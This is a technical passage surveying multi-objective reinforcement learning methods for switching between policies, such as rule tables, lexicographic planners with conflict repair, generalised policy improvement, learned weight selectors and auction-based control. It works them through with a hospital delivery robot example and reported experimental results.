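The reference state is hard to use in practice because a machine may rarely return to exactly the same state. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) replaces it with a set of states that the machine revisits after a minimum time. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) found that two steering algorithms performed substantially better than fixed deterministic policies. One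 of them, Q-steering, did significantly better than the other when the program had no information about which states recur. Vamplew and colleagues also let a person move the target on a picture of the Pareto front during learning, and applied Q-steering to a home battery charged by solar panels.

A sequence of policies can meet a target on average and still miss it at individual moments. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) describes a room whose cooler always takes it below the desired temperature range and whose heater always takes it above. Switching between the two keeps the average temperature in range, but the room is always too cold or too hot.

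The hospital would have a similar problem if the controller counted actual contacts. One contact in the first 20 deliveries gives an average of 5%, which would not fall back to 1.25% until the 80th delivery, even with no further contact. A robot that had been lucky enough to touch nobody in 50 deliveries would have a rate of zero, so the controller would choose Fast whenever deliveries were running late, even if the robot was approaching someone.

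### A bold policy followed by a cautious one

In a reach-avoid problem, a controller must reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*, maximise the probability of reaching the goal while keeping the probability of entering the forbidden region below a limit. They prove that a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, can do far worse than one that changes over time.

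The proof uses an example with three states, which can be pictured as a robot at a doorway. The robot can wait there forever or try to cross. For example, each try might leave it at the doorway 90% of the time, get it across 9% of the time and cause a collision 1% of the time. If it keeps trying, it has a 90% chance of eventually crossing and a 10% chance of colliding. Lowering the probability that it tries at each step delays the outcome but doesn't change these chances. If the limit on collisions is 9%, the only stationary policy allowed is to wait forever, so the robot never crosses.

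A single random choice at the start solves the problem. With probability 90% the robot commits to trying until it crosses or collides, and otherwise it waits forever. Overall, it crosses with probability 81% and collides with probability 9%. A robot that isn't allowed to choose at random can do nearly as well by counting its tries and giving up after 21, in which case it crosses with probability 80.2% and collides with probability 8.9%. By changing the numbers in this example, Omidi and colleagues bring the gap between stationary and time-varying policies as close to 100 percentage points as they like.

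In a second example, with six states, the controller must stay safe with probability at least 85%:

| Policy | Reaches the goal | Stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 38.32% | 95.74% |
| Bold | 59.05% | 81.25% |
| Bold, then cautious | 53.69% | 85.00% |

The cautious policy meets the limit with a lot to spare, and the bold one breaks it. Starting with the bold policy and then switching permanently to the cautious one reaches the goal as often as any policy can within the limit. In each state the selector switches with a probability computed beforehand, and it uses one bit of memory to record whether the switch has happened. The construction comes from earlier work by Krass and Vrieze. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) lists the need for this bit among its limitations, though one bit is very little memory for a robot.

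The controller would also average 53.69% and 85% if it never switched during a run and instead used the bold policy for 74% of runs and the cautious one for the rest. The example therefore shows that two policies can beat one fixed rule, but not that switching during a run is better than choosing one policy for each run.

Omidi and colleagues also simulated a ship heading for port in a windy river, with an island to avoid and a patch of shallow water where it could anchor. At a required safety of 93.22%, the switching policy reached port with probability 16.0%, compared with 13.8% for the stationary policy built from the same solution. This relative gain of about 16% was the largest among the 12 safety levels tested, and at three levels there was no gain. A different stationary policy might have come closer to the switching policy's performance.

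Much of the ship's safety comes from abandoning the voyage. With a 95% safety requirement, it anchors permanently in shallow water with probability 86.7% and reaches port with probability 8.3%. Lowering the requirement to 85% raises the chance of reaching port to 40.1%. A hospital robot would need a similar place to stop, where it wouldn't block people. The guarantees apply only to the grid model of the river that the researchers estimated from simulations, and don't automatically carry over to a real ship.

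### Choosing the best-rated action in each state

The selector could avoid the wasted trip down the hall by comparing policies from where the robot is now. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a rule that they call generalised policy improvement. Let $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ be the expected total on each objective if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi_i$. For preference weights $\mathbf{w}$, the rating of that action is

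$$Q_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi_i}(s,a) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

and the rule picks the action with the highest rating under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\ \max_i\ Q_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good, from every state, as the best single policy in the set:

$$Q_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi}(s,a) \geq \max_i Q_{\mathbf{w}}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

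The proof adds choices one at a time. Suppose the machine takes the best-rated action now and then follows the policy that gave the rating until the end. It does at least as well as under any single policy, because each policy's own next action was among the options. If it chooses again at the next state before settling on one policy, it cannot do worse, because it can still continue with the previous policy. The same argument applies to each further choice, and discounting makes the rewards after the last choice count for less and less. In the limit, the machine chooses at every step, as the rule specifies.

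Halfway down the hall, continuing with Fast takes 5 more minutes and adds 1.0% risk, while turning back to start Careful takes 25 minutes and adds 1.5%. Continuing is both faster and less risky, so the rule selects it however time and risk are weighted.

The rule can also find combinations that nobody stored. In the shared corridor, suppose a percentage point of risk counts as 10 minutes. Fast then totals 30 minutes and Careful 25. In the empty half, driving quickly for a few metres and then following Careful rates better than following Careful all the way, so the robot speeds up. In the crowded half it slows down, and the whole delivery totals 21.5 minutes. Barreto and colleagues note that the rule is strictly better than every stored policy when no single one of them is best in all states.

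The resulting policy may not be the best possible, and it may do worse than a stored policy on one objective, just as this delivery is slower than one made by Fast. The guarantee also depends on accurate ratings. If each rating may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\epsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. With learned ratings and long tasks, the guarantee can become very weak.

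### When the weights change during the run

The proof compares totals under one set of weights. If the weights at step $t$ are $\mathbf{w}_t$, the total that matters is

$$\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\mathbf{r}(1) + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\mathbf{r}(2) + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{w}_3^{\top}\mathbf{r}(3) + \cdots$$

but the ratings apply today's weights to every future reward. When the weights change, the guarantee starts afresh from the current state: from there on, the robot will do at least as well under the new weights as any stored policy would, provided the weights don't change again. The comparison from the start of the run is lost. The robot may end up with a worse total than one policy would have earned alone, even on every objective.

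For example, suppose Fast uses the main hall, where the first half is empty (0.2% risk) and the second half is crowded (1.8%), and Careful uses the back corridor. The robot can only go on or turn back. At the start, a percentage point of risk counts as 2 minutes, so the robot enters the hall. Halfway along, an operator raises this to 30 minutes. With risk converted to minutes, going on now totals 59 minutes and turning back totals 46, so the robot turns back. The whole trip takes 30 minutes with a 0.9% risk, whereas using Careful from the start would have taken 20 minutes with a 0.5% risk. Each decision was right under the weights at the time. If the operator kept changing the value, the robot might go back and forth without arriving. Written rules face the same danger at the border between two contexts.

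If engineers can predict how the weights will change, they can restore the guarantee by adding the time or context to the state and learning new ratings from rewards that use the changing weights. This turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward. They can't do this if an operator changes the weights without warning.

Changing the weights can also help pursue a fixed preference. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a task that requires avoiding something at first and moving towards it later, which constant weights cannot express. The option keyboard handles this with a second learned policy that sets the working weights in each state. If the working weights always equal the user's weights, the method reduces to generalised policy improvement. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues,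 2025) shows how to build a set of base policies from which the keyboard can produce an optimal policy for any fixed linear preference. This result does not cover a user whose preference changes during the run.

### Remembering the risk already taken

Suppose the hospital limits the chance of contact to 1% per delivery, and the selector allows any policy whose risk over the rest of the route is at most 1%. If the risk is spread evenly along the route, Balanced passes this check at the start, with a risk of 1.0%. Halfway along, Fast passes too, because half a delivery on Fast carries a 1.0% risk. If the selector switches to Fast at that point, the total risk for the delivery is about 1.5%, even though both policies passed the check.

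Like the drone scheduler with its energy, the selector has to keep a budget. It starts with $b_0 = 1\%$, subtracts the risk $c_t$ taken at each step, and switches to a policy $\pi'$ only if the risk of finishing the delivery under $\pi'$ fits within what is left:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t, \qquad C^{\pi'}(s_t) \leq b_t$$

After half a delivery on Balanced, the remaining budget is 0.5%, so Fast is not allowed. As with the fifteen-minute deadline, the right policy at a junction depends on what the run has already used, so a rule based only on position and speed isn't enough. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Tian and Fain, handles the same dependence for non-linear utilities by adding the time and the accumulated reward to the Bellman equation. The larger state makes the problem harder. With 200 positions and 50 levels of remaining budget, there are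 10,000 combinations to plan for.

Omidi and colleagues' method needs only one bit because it calculates the switching probabilities in advance, for a known model and one permanent switch. If an operator can change policies at any moment, that calculation no longer applies and the selector needs the running total.

For the 1% limit to apply to the delivery as a whole, the selector has to count the risk the robot has already taken, even if it led to no contact. Counting only the remaining risk could be defended on the grounds that no other risk matters to the people still ahead, but it would give the robot a new 1% allowance at every check.

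The budget must also count estimated risk, because a count of contacts stays at zero until the robot hits someone. If the risk estimates were measured on a dry floor, the selector would subtract too little at each step on a wet one, and the robot could exceed the limit while the remaining budget was still positive.

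## Written rules that map context to policy

The simplest selector is a table that an operator writes and anyone can read. Each row names a context and the policy to use in it. To write the table, the operator has to decide which features define a context, which policy each context gets, which context takes priority when several apply, what the robot does when none applies, and who may override the result.

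### A rule table for the delivery robot

The hospital's table might look like this. The robot goes down the rows and uses the first one that applies.

| Priority | Context | Test | Policy | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet floor | Cleaners have marked the corridor as wet | Careful | Nobody |
| 2 | Visitors | The corridor is public and it is visiting time | Careful | Ward manager |
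| 3 | Urgent sample | The dispatcher has marked the load as urgent | Fast | Dispatcher |
| 4 | Staff corridor | The map shows a staff-only corridor | Balanced | Dispatcher |
| Default | Anything else | No row applies, or a reading is missing | Careful | Nobody |

The tests should use features that the policies don't change. If a row selected Careful above one metre per second, Careful would slow the robot down, the row would stop applying, and the robot would speed up again.

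The order of the rows determines which rule applies to an urgent sample in a public corridor at visiting time. Here row 2 applies, so the sample travels no faster than the laundry. A hospital that wants Balanced instead needs an extra row for "urgent and visitors" above row 2. Four yes-or-no tests have 16 combinations, so someone has to check them all for unintended results.

If a reading is missing, the robot has to switch to the default instead of moving on to the next row. Otherwise, a robot that lost its connection to the cleaners' system could skip row 1 and run Fast on a wet floor. The override column also needs an expiry, such as the end of the delivery, or a choice the dispatcher made at nine in the morning could still be in force at visiting time.

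### One ordering of objectives per context

Instead of a finished policy, the operator can give each context an ordering of objectives and leave a planner to work out the policy. In a strict or lexicographic ordering, the planner compares two policies on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second:

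$$\mathbf{V} >_{\text{lex}} \mathbf{V}' \iff \exists k:\ V_1 = V'_1,\ \ldots,\ V_{k-1} = V'_{k-1},\ V_k > V'_k$$

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a planner that uses a different ordering of objectives in each context. In the paper's example, a car puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. The operator supplies the contexts, an ordering of objectives for each, a priority order over the contexts, and a map $\mathcal{Z}$ that assigns every state to one context. Where two contexts overlap, the map assigns the state to the one with higher priority. A context can also change the rewards themselves.

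The planner then works as follows:

1. For each context, it pretends that this context covers the whole environment and computes a policy $\pi_c$ for every state.
2. It merges these policies. In each state, the robot takes the action that the policy for that state's context recommends, so $\pi_G(s) = \pi_{\mathcal{Z}(s)}(s)$.
3. It checks whether the robot can reach its goal from every state under the merged policy.
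4. If not, it recomputes the policies for some of the contexts and checks again.

Step 1 uses lexicographic value iteration, which Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). The algorithm calculates how good each action is for the top objective, keeps only the best actions, and chooses among them by the next objective. Wray and colleagues already allowed the order of objectives to vary between regions of the state space. Rustagi and colleagues add the explicit map from states to contexts, context-specific rewards, and the last two steps, which deal with a problem at the borders between contexts.

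### A loop across a context border

Suppose the robot has to reach a ward on this small grid:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main corridor** | A | B | C | D | Ward |
| **Back passage** | E | F | G | H | I |

A wall separates the two rows except at the ends, where the robot can move between A and E and between I and the ward. C and D belong to the waiting room, where the ordering is contact first, then time. The other cells are staff areas, where the ordering is time first, then contact. D is crowded, and the robot has a 1% chance of contact each time it enters. There is no risk of contact in any other cell.

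From B, the ward is three moves away through the waiting room and seven through the back passage, so the time-first policy moves the robot to C. From C, continuing through D takes two moves with a 1% risk, while turning back and using the passage takes eight moves with no risk, so the contact-first policy moves the robot back to B. Under the merged policy, the robot moves back and forth between B and C forever.

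Either policy alone would have completed the delivery. The robot loops because each policy was computed as if it would stay in control all the way to the ward. The robot's readings are accurate, so this differs from the rapid switching that noisy readings cause and that hysteresis and dwell times are meant to prevent.

### Finding the loop and repairing it

To find loops, the planner gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state a starting value of 0. It then updates each state repeatedly from the states that the merged policy leads to:

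$$V_r(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi_G(s), s')\, V_r(s')$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the chosen action. Value spreads backwards from the goal along every route that leads there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cells D and I get 0.9, H gets 0.81, and E, five moves from the ward, gets 0.59. A, B and C stay at 0 because the merged policy never takes the robot from any of them to the ward, which Rustagi and colleagues call a conflict. On very long routes, the values can become so small that a computer rounds them to zero, leading to a false report of a conflict. The researchers suggest using logarithms to avoid this.

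The repair starts with the lowest-priority context that has a stuck state. The planner keeps the actions in all higher-priority contexts fixed and recomputes the policies for this context and any below it, from highest to lowest priority. If the check still finds a loop, the planner adds the next higher context to the set it recomputes and tries again.

Suppose the waiting room in the grid has priority over the staff areas. The planner keeps the move from C back to B and recomputes the staff policy. Going to C now only returns the robot to B, so the quickest route from B is through the back passage. The delivery takes seven moves, and the hospital's rule protecting the waiting room is unchanged.

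The same procedure fails when the priorities are reversed. The planner keeps the move from B to C and recomputes the waiting-room policy. At C the robot can enter D, with a 1% risk, or go back and never arrive, with no risk. Avoiding contact has priority, so it goes back. Adding the staff areas to the set doesn't help, because the planner recomputes the staff policy first, as though every cell were a staff area, and gets the move from B to C again. The procedure does not find the route through the back passage, though it is still available.

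Rustagi and colleagues state that the repair always finds a loop-free policy when one exists under the priority order. The grid shows that the existence of a safe route is not enough to meet this condition. Their proof relies on the fact that rewriting a context leaves the higher-priority ones unchanged, but this does not establish that the policy will reach the goal in a context that ranks another objective above reaching it. The published procedure also returns its last policy even if a loop remains, so engineers need to look at the result of the final check.

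The check also detects only states from which the robot has no chance of reaching the goal. A state from which the robot reaches the goal once in a hundred attempts would pass.

### What the planner has to know

The method assumes a finite list of states and a known model of where each action leads, so it suits a robot choosing a route across a floor plan better than one controlling its joints. The worst-case time for the repair grows with the square of the number of states and the square of the number of contexts, so a floor plan with twice as many cells could take four times as long.

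The map from states to contexts must also stay fixed. If a corridor becomes public at two o'clock, either the state must include the time of day or the planner must make a new plan at two. The framework does not account for human overrides, which can create new loops. If the ward manager can change the policy in row 2, engineers should run the check on the merged policy with and without that change.

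When nobody has written the map, Rustagi and colleagues infer it from an expert's recorded trajectories $\tau$. For each state, the program estimates the probability of each context $c$ from the action the expert took and the reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ that followed:

$$\Pr(c \mid s, \mathbf{r}, \tau) \propto \sum_a \Pr(\mathbf{r} \mid s, a, c)\ \Pr(a \mid s, c, \tau)\ \Pr(c \mid \tau)$$

The factors for rewards and actions are each 0 or 1. A context remains a candidate if its rewards match the recorded ones and its policy would have taken the expert's action. The last factor is a prior, which the program estimates from how often each context fits the expert's choices. For states the expert never visited, the program gives all contexts equal prior probability and relies on the computed policies. It breaks ties by choosing the higher-priority context.

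This method can mislabel a location if the expert avoids loops. On the grid, such an expert would turn left at B towards the back passage. The time-first policy from step 1 turns right at B and the contact-first policy turns left, so if both contexts have the same rewards, the program labels B as part of the waiting room. The label does no harm on deliveries to this ward, but it could make the robot needlessly cautious at B on other routes.

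### Results in simulation and on a robot

Rustagi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: an underwater robot collecting samples near coral, a warehouse robot avoiding slippery tiles and narrow corridors with workers, and a taxi choosing between ordinary roads and roads where it can drive itself. They ran 100 trials across five versions of each task. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

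| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts solved in order of priority | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Neural network with context-dependent weights | 62.4% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Merged policy without repair | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Merged policy with repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With repair, map inferred from an expert | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

Without repair, the rate of conflicts was 19.8% for the underwater robot, 34.2% in the warehouse and 6.7% for the taxi. With repair it was zero, even when the program inferred the map from ten expert trajectories per version. The taxi with an inferred map still missed its goal in more than a third of runs, and its results varied widely between runs. Its map had wrong context labels but passed the check, which requires only some chance of reaching the goal from every state.

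The repaired policy with a known map also had the highest score on its worst objective in every task. This is a slightly odd measure of success here, and weaker evidence than the arrival rates, because it rewards an even balance between objectives, whereas the orderings give one of them priority.

The team then ran the warehouse task on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with five trials per method. Without repair, the robot never reached its goal. With repair and a known map, it scored 0.90 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for keeping out of the workers' way, on a normalised scale where higher is better. The network with context-dependent weights scored 0.43 and 0.83. The trials show that the loop problem occurs on a physical robot, but five trials in one indoor layout give little evidence of how often it would occur in a real building.

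### Strict orderings compared with weights

An ordering is easier to state than a set of weights. An operator can say "avoid contact first, then save time" without deciding how many minutes a percentage point of risk is worth, and the result doesn't depend on whether the software measures time in minutes or hours. But an ordering is much coarser, because two objectives can be ordered in only two ways. Putting time first selects Fast and putting avoiding contact first selects Careful, so no strict ordering selects Balanced.

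Under a strict ordering, a small gain in a higher-ranked objective also outweighs any loss in a lower-ranked one. Suppose engineers add a policy called Crawl, which takes 60 minutes and has a 0.49% chance of contact, compared with 20 minutes and 0.50% for Careful. An ordering that ranks contact first selects Crawl, so every delivery takes 40 minutes longer to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. With linear weights, the robot would use Crawl only if the hospital valued a one-percentage-point reduction in risk at more than 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days.

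Some people may want that commitment where the harm is grave enough. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state it as an axiom called Safety First, under which an option with any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every option with none. They show that no single numerical reward can represent such preferences. For a fixed list of policies, a large enough safety weight gives the same choice as the ordering, and here any weight above 4,000 minutes per point is enough. But if engineers added a policy that removed another 0.0001 of a point for one extra minute, the weight would have to rise above 10,000.

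A strict ordering has an advantage over a limit on the risk per delivery because the selector does not have to keep a running total of risk. The risk already taken is the same for every remaining option, so it cannot change their ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues build this into their framework by assuming that past events do not affect preferences about the future.

In practice, exact ties are rare. If the estimated risks of two routes are 0.5012% and 0.5013%, a planner that ranks safety above time picks the safer one, however much longer it takes. Wray and colleagues therefore allow slack, a small loss on an important objective that the planner may accept to improve the next one. In their driving example, the planner prioritizes roads where the car can drive itself if the driver is tired, with no slack. If the driver is rested, it prioritizes the fastest route, perhaps with some slack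 so that the car can use more of those roads.

With a slack of 0.02 points on contact, the hospital's robot would go back to Careful, which is within 0.02 of Crawl and much quicker. A slack of 0.6 points would select Balanced. To keep the total loss on objective $i$ within a slack of $\delta_i$, the planner keeps only those actions that satisfy

$$\max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \leq (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i$$

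where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected total on objective $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ allows for the possibility that the robot uses its full allowance at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a slack of 0.6 points becomes 0.006 points per decision. The planner would reject a single shortcut that cost 0.1 points, even if that were the only concession in the whole delivery. Wray and colleagues say that engineers can relax the bound in practice. Newer planners also use slack: *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action within a small tolerance of the best before it considers the next objective.

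Another option is a threshold beyond which an objective stops counting, as in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With a threshold of 1% on contact, the robot uses Balanced, as it would under a 1% limit. Unlike the limit, the ordering still selects the safest policy when every policy exceeds 1%. However, a threshold on a whole delivery again requires the running total.

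Both remedies need numbers from the operator, which the ordering was supposed to avoid. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises two earlier learning methods for using thresholds that depend on the scale of the rewards and take prior knowledge and repeated tuning to set. A reasonable compromise for the hospital is to use orderings with a stated slack where one concern clearly comes first, and weights where staff do trade minutes against risk.

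### Helping operators choose among many policies

The hospital's table has only three policies, but a training run can produce dozens. In *MORL4PC*, Kotecha, Bloor and colleagues (2025) propose giving the operators of a chemical plant a whole Pareto front of policies to switch between as conditions change. They produce policies for a simulated stirred-tank reactor with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the better networks. The policies trade off how accurately they keep the product at its target concentration against costs, including heating and emergency shutdowns.

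In one test, deposits gradually built up in the reactor and made heat transfer less efficient. Switching between policies kept the concentration much closer to its target than using one policy throughout, with little difference in cost. But Kotecha and colleagues don't give the rule for when to switch or which policy to use, so plant operators would have to write their own. They would probably start from the graph of error against cost, which can leave out important differences between policies.

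In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) examined 12 policies for a simulated car on a highway. All 12 avoided collisions, but they differed in how they traded speed against keeping to the right-hand lane. Three fast policies had similar scores, but two overtook freely while the third always stayed well behind the car in front.

To reveal this, the researchers ran each policy 50 times and picked out the five states where the choice of action mattered most, measured by the gap between the best and the worst action:

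$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

They made short videos around these states and grouped the policies by both scores and behaviour, so an operator could watch one typical policy from each group instead of all 12. Grouping by scores alone and grouping by behaviour alone mostly agreed at close to chance level. The reported measurements cover how well the groups separate, but not whether operators make better choices with them.

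The method needs access to a policy's action values, which not every training method provides. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by training a network to summarise recorded runs directly. The program then flags pairs of policies that have similar scores but behave very differently. In a simple test, a submarine could collect treasure on its left or right, and policies with nearly the same scores went in opposite directions. If the waters on the left were closed to the submarine but no objective covered this, the scores would not show which policies entered them.

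On a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 160 policies, policies with similar scores usually behaved similarly. In one exception, one of two neighbouring policies lunged forward with large, abrupt movements while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. On a simulated two-legged runner with 80 policies, the flagged differences were hard to see in the videos. Mone and colleagues leave it to people to decide whether a flagged difference matters.

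An operator may also want to know which parts of a policy's behaviour produce its scores. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) cuts recorded runs into 20-step segments, groups similar ones, and retrains a smaller policy with one group left out. On the simulated runner, with equal weights on speed and energy saving, leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Leaving out a group of long strides lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%.

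These explanations describe the smaller policy, which can differ from the one the operator would use. In this test, the smaller policy's speed score was about 10% below the original's before the researchers removed anything. At a weight of 0.75 on speed, removing any one group changed either score by less than 5%, so the method could not attribute the trade-off to any particular movement.

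## Learned selectors

A hand-written table covers only the contexts its author thought of, and the author is unlikely to make it change a robot's priorities several times during a single turn. Engineers can instead use reinforcement learning to train a selector whose actions determine how another policy behaves.

### Setting the weights fifty times a second

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) presents a system from Disney Research that makes simulated characters and robots imitate recorded human movement. Its preference-conditioned policy takes seven weights. Six apply to rewards for matching the recording in different respects, such as upper-body joint angles or speed of movement, and the seventh applies to a reward for smoothness. The selector is a higher-level network that outputs a new set of weights 50 times a second. It takes as input the character's state, the current frame of the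 recording and a summary of the surrounding frames.

A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell simulated movement from recorded movement. The selector's reward is higher when the two are harder to tell apart, and isn't a sum of the seven objectives. The lower policy stays frozen while the selector learns. Training the lower policy directly on the discriminator's reward made it collapse into a narrow range of movements, so learning in two stages had a practical benefit.

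Over 80,000 simulated episodes of 30 seconds, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees with the selector and 10.02 degrees with seven equal weights. A separately trained discriminator also scored the selector's movements as more realistic. But equal weights are a weak baseline, and some of the gain might have come from choosing better weights rather than from changing them during the motion.

On a real two-legged robot, the researchers set the weights by hand. A double pirouette needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up rotation, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these settings took about a day, compared with five days to train the policy. The pirouette is evidence that changing weights mid-movement can help a physical robot, but it was a single rehearsed sequence and did not use the learned selector.

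### Choosing how fast to run an existing policy

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPEEDTUNING*, leave the task policy as it is and learn only how fast to run it. Their task policy controls a two-armed robot by imitating a human operator, and it predicts a whole chunk of upcoming joint positions at once. The selector observes recent joint readings and camera images and picks a speed multiplier from a fixed list. The program then moves through the chunk at that speed, interpolating between positions. The robot takes 50 steps a second and the selector chooses every ten steps, so the speed can change five times a second. The selector's reward is

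$$r = \alpha\, v^{\beta} + r_{\text{task}}$$

where $v$ is the chosen speed, $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how much speed counts. The main experiments use $\beta = 2$.

On three simulated and three real tasks, the robot worked more than 2.4 times as fast as with the original policy. It poured almonds from a can in 200 steps instead of 500, moving quickly to open the lid and pick up the can, then slowing down to pour. The researchers also ran the task policy at many constant speeds, and SpeedTuning combined speed and success better than any of them. This baseline is more demanding than AMOR's, because beating it shows that varying the speed was better than picking a good constant one. The real-robot evidence is more limited, with 20 episodes per task. The researchers stopped training there before the selector had fully converged,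 which they suggest may explain its slightly lower success rate.

In a simulated task with a swinging tea bag, the robot was faster when the selector acted every five steps and succeeded more often when it acted every 25. Without camera images, the selector still chose high speeds but the robot failed much more often.

### Policies that compete for control

Some designs have no separate selector. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) put several learners in one robot, each with its own objective. Each used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of every action in every state. In each state, control tends to go to the learner that would lose most if another one acted. W-learning compares losses on different objectives, whereas generalised policy improvement rates all actions under one shared set of weights. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*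 (2024) uses a later version that gives each objective two neural networks, one to rate actions and one to estimate the loss. It trades a computer system's response time against the cost of its configuration.

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) replaces the estimated loss with a bid. Each objective has a policy that observes the machine's state and all the current objectives, then outputs an action and a bid. The highest bidder controls the machine for a fixed number of steps, after which the policies bid again. Each policy is trained on its reward for its own objective minus a penalty proportional to its bid. The penalty applies either to the winner alone or to every bidder. Without it, all the policies learned to bid too high.

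The value of control to policy $i$ in state $s$ is the difference between what it can expect if it wins the next auction and what it can expect if it loses:

$$G_i(s) = V_i^{\text{win}}(s) - V_i^{\text{lose}}(s)$$

Shabadi and Mallik analyse equilibria of the winner-pays auction with whole-number bids up to $\beta$ and a charge of $\rho$ per unit. An equilibrium is a set of fixed bids in which no policy can do better by changing only its own bid. In every equilibrium, the policy with the largest $G_i$ wins if its lead over every other policy exceeds $\rho$ and the charge for a maximum bid exceeds the largest $G_i$.

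Suppose the hospital's robot has a Time policy, whose reward is minus the minutes taken, and a Safety policy, whose reward is minus the percentage points of contact risk. At a junction, Time would send the robot through the waiting room and Safety would send it down the back passage. Each policy bids from 0 to 30 for control, and the winner's reward is reduced by 0.5 per unit bid. The rest of the delivery takes 8 minutes if Time wins and 12 if it loses, so control adds 4 to Time's reward before the deduction. The remaining risk is 0.5 points if Safety wins and 1.5 if it loses, so control adds 1 to Safety's. If Safety bids 2, Time can bid 3 and still gain 2.5 after a deduction of 1.5. To outbid that, Safety would have to bid 4, which would deduct 2 for a gain of 1. Time therefore wins, and the robot goes through the waiting room.

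Now suppose an engineer records risk as contacts per thousand deliveries instead of per hundred:

| | Risk per hundred | Risk per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control to Time | 4 | 4 |
| Value of control to Safety | 1 | 10 |
| Bid at which Time breaks even | 8 | 8 |
| Bid at which Safety breaks even | 2 | 20 |
| Winner | Time | Safety |

Safety can now bid 9 against Time's 8, pay 4.5 and come out 5.5 ahead. The robot takes the back passage, although the building, the risks and the hospital's priorities have not changed. If the engineer multiplies Safety's reward by $k$, Safety wins once $k$ is clearly above 4, which amounts to deciding that a percentage point is worth more than four minutes. The scale of the rewards therefore acts as a set of preference weights, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

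When every bidder pays, the winner is less predictable. With at least three policies, the one with the highest value of control wins with probability $1 - G_2/(2G_1)$, where $G_1$ is its value and $G_2$ is the second highest. If a third policy had a lower value of control than Safety, Time would win the first auction in the table with probability 87.5%. In the remaining 12.5% of cases, another policy would take over, even though Time's value of control was four times Safety's.

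### How the auction performed

Shabadi and Mallik tested the method only in simulation. In one task, a robot on a 30-by-30 grid fed up to eight wandering cats. A cat left if it waited too long, and the score was the number of cats fed minus the number that left. The other tasks were two Atari games, Assault and Air-Raid, with one policy for each enemy ship. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

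| Method | Cats | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, every bidder pays | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Auction, winner pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| Single policy | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |

In the cat-feeding task, the single policy's score is the best of three versions trained with different rewards. In Air-Raid, the single policy's scores varied so much between runs that the auction's lead is uncertain. The auction also worked with new objectives without retraining, and when the researchers added copies of the cat-feeding policy, the robot continued to perform well with up to 14 cats.

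Bidding may not explain all of the auction's advantage over the single policy. In Assault, the policies usually bid zero, which left control to chance, yet the auction still scored far higher. Much of that advantage probably came from giving each policy one target to learn about. Bidding mattered more in the cat task, where the policies performed poorly with only one bid level. The theorem doesn't fully cover that task, because the highest bid carried a penalty of 0.6 while feeding a cat earned 50. Whenever control decided whether a cat got fed, it was worth far more than the maximum penalty.

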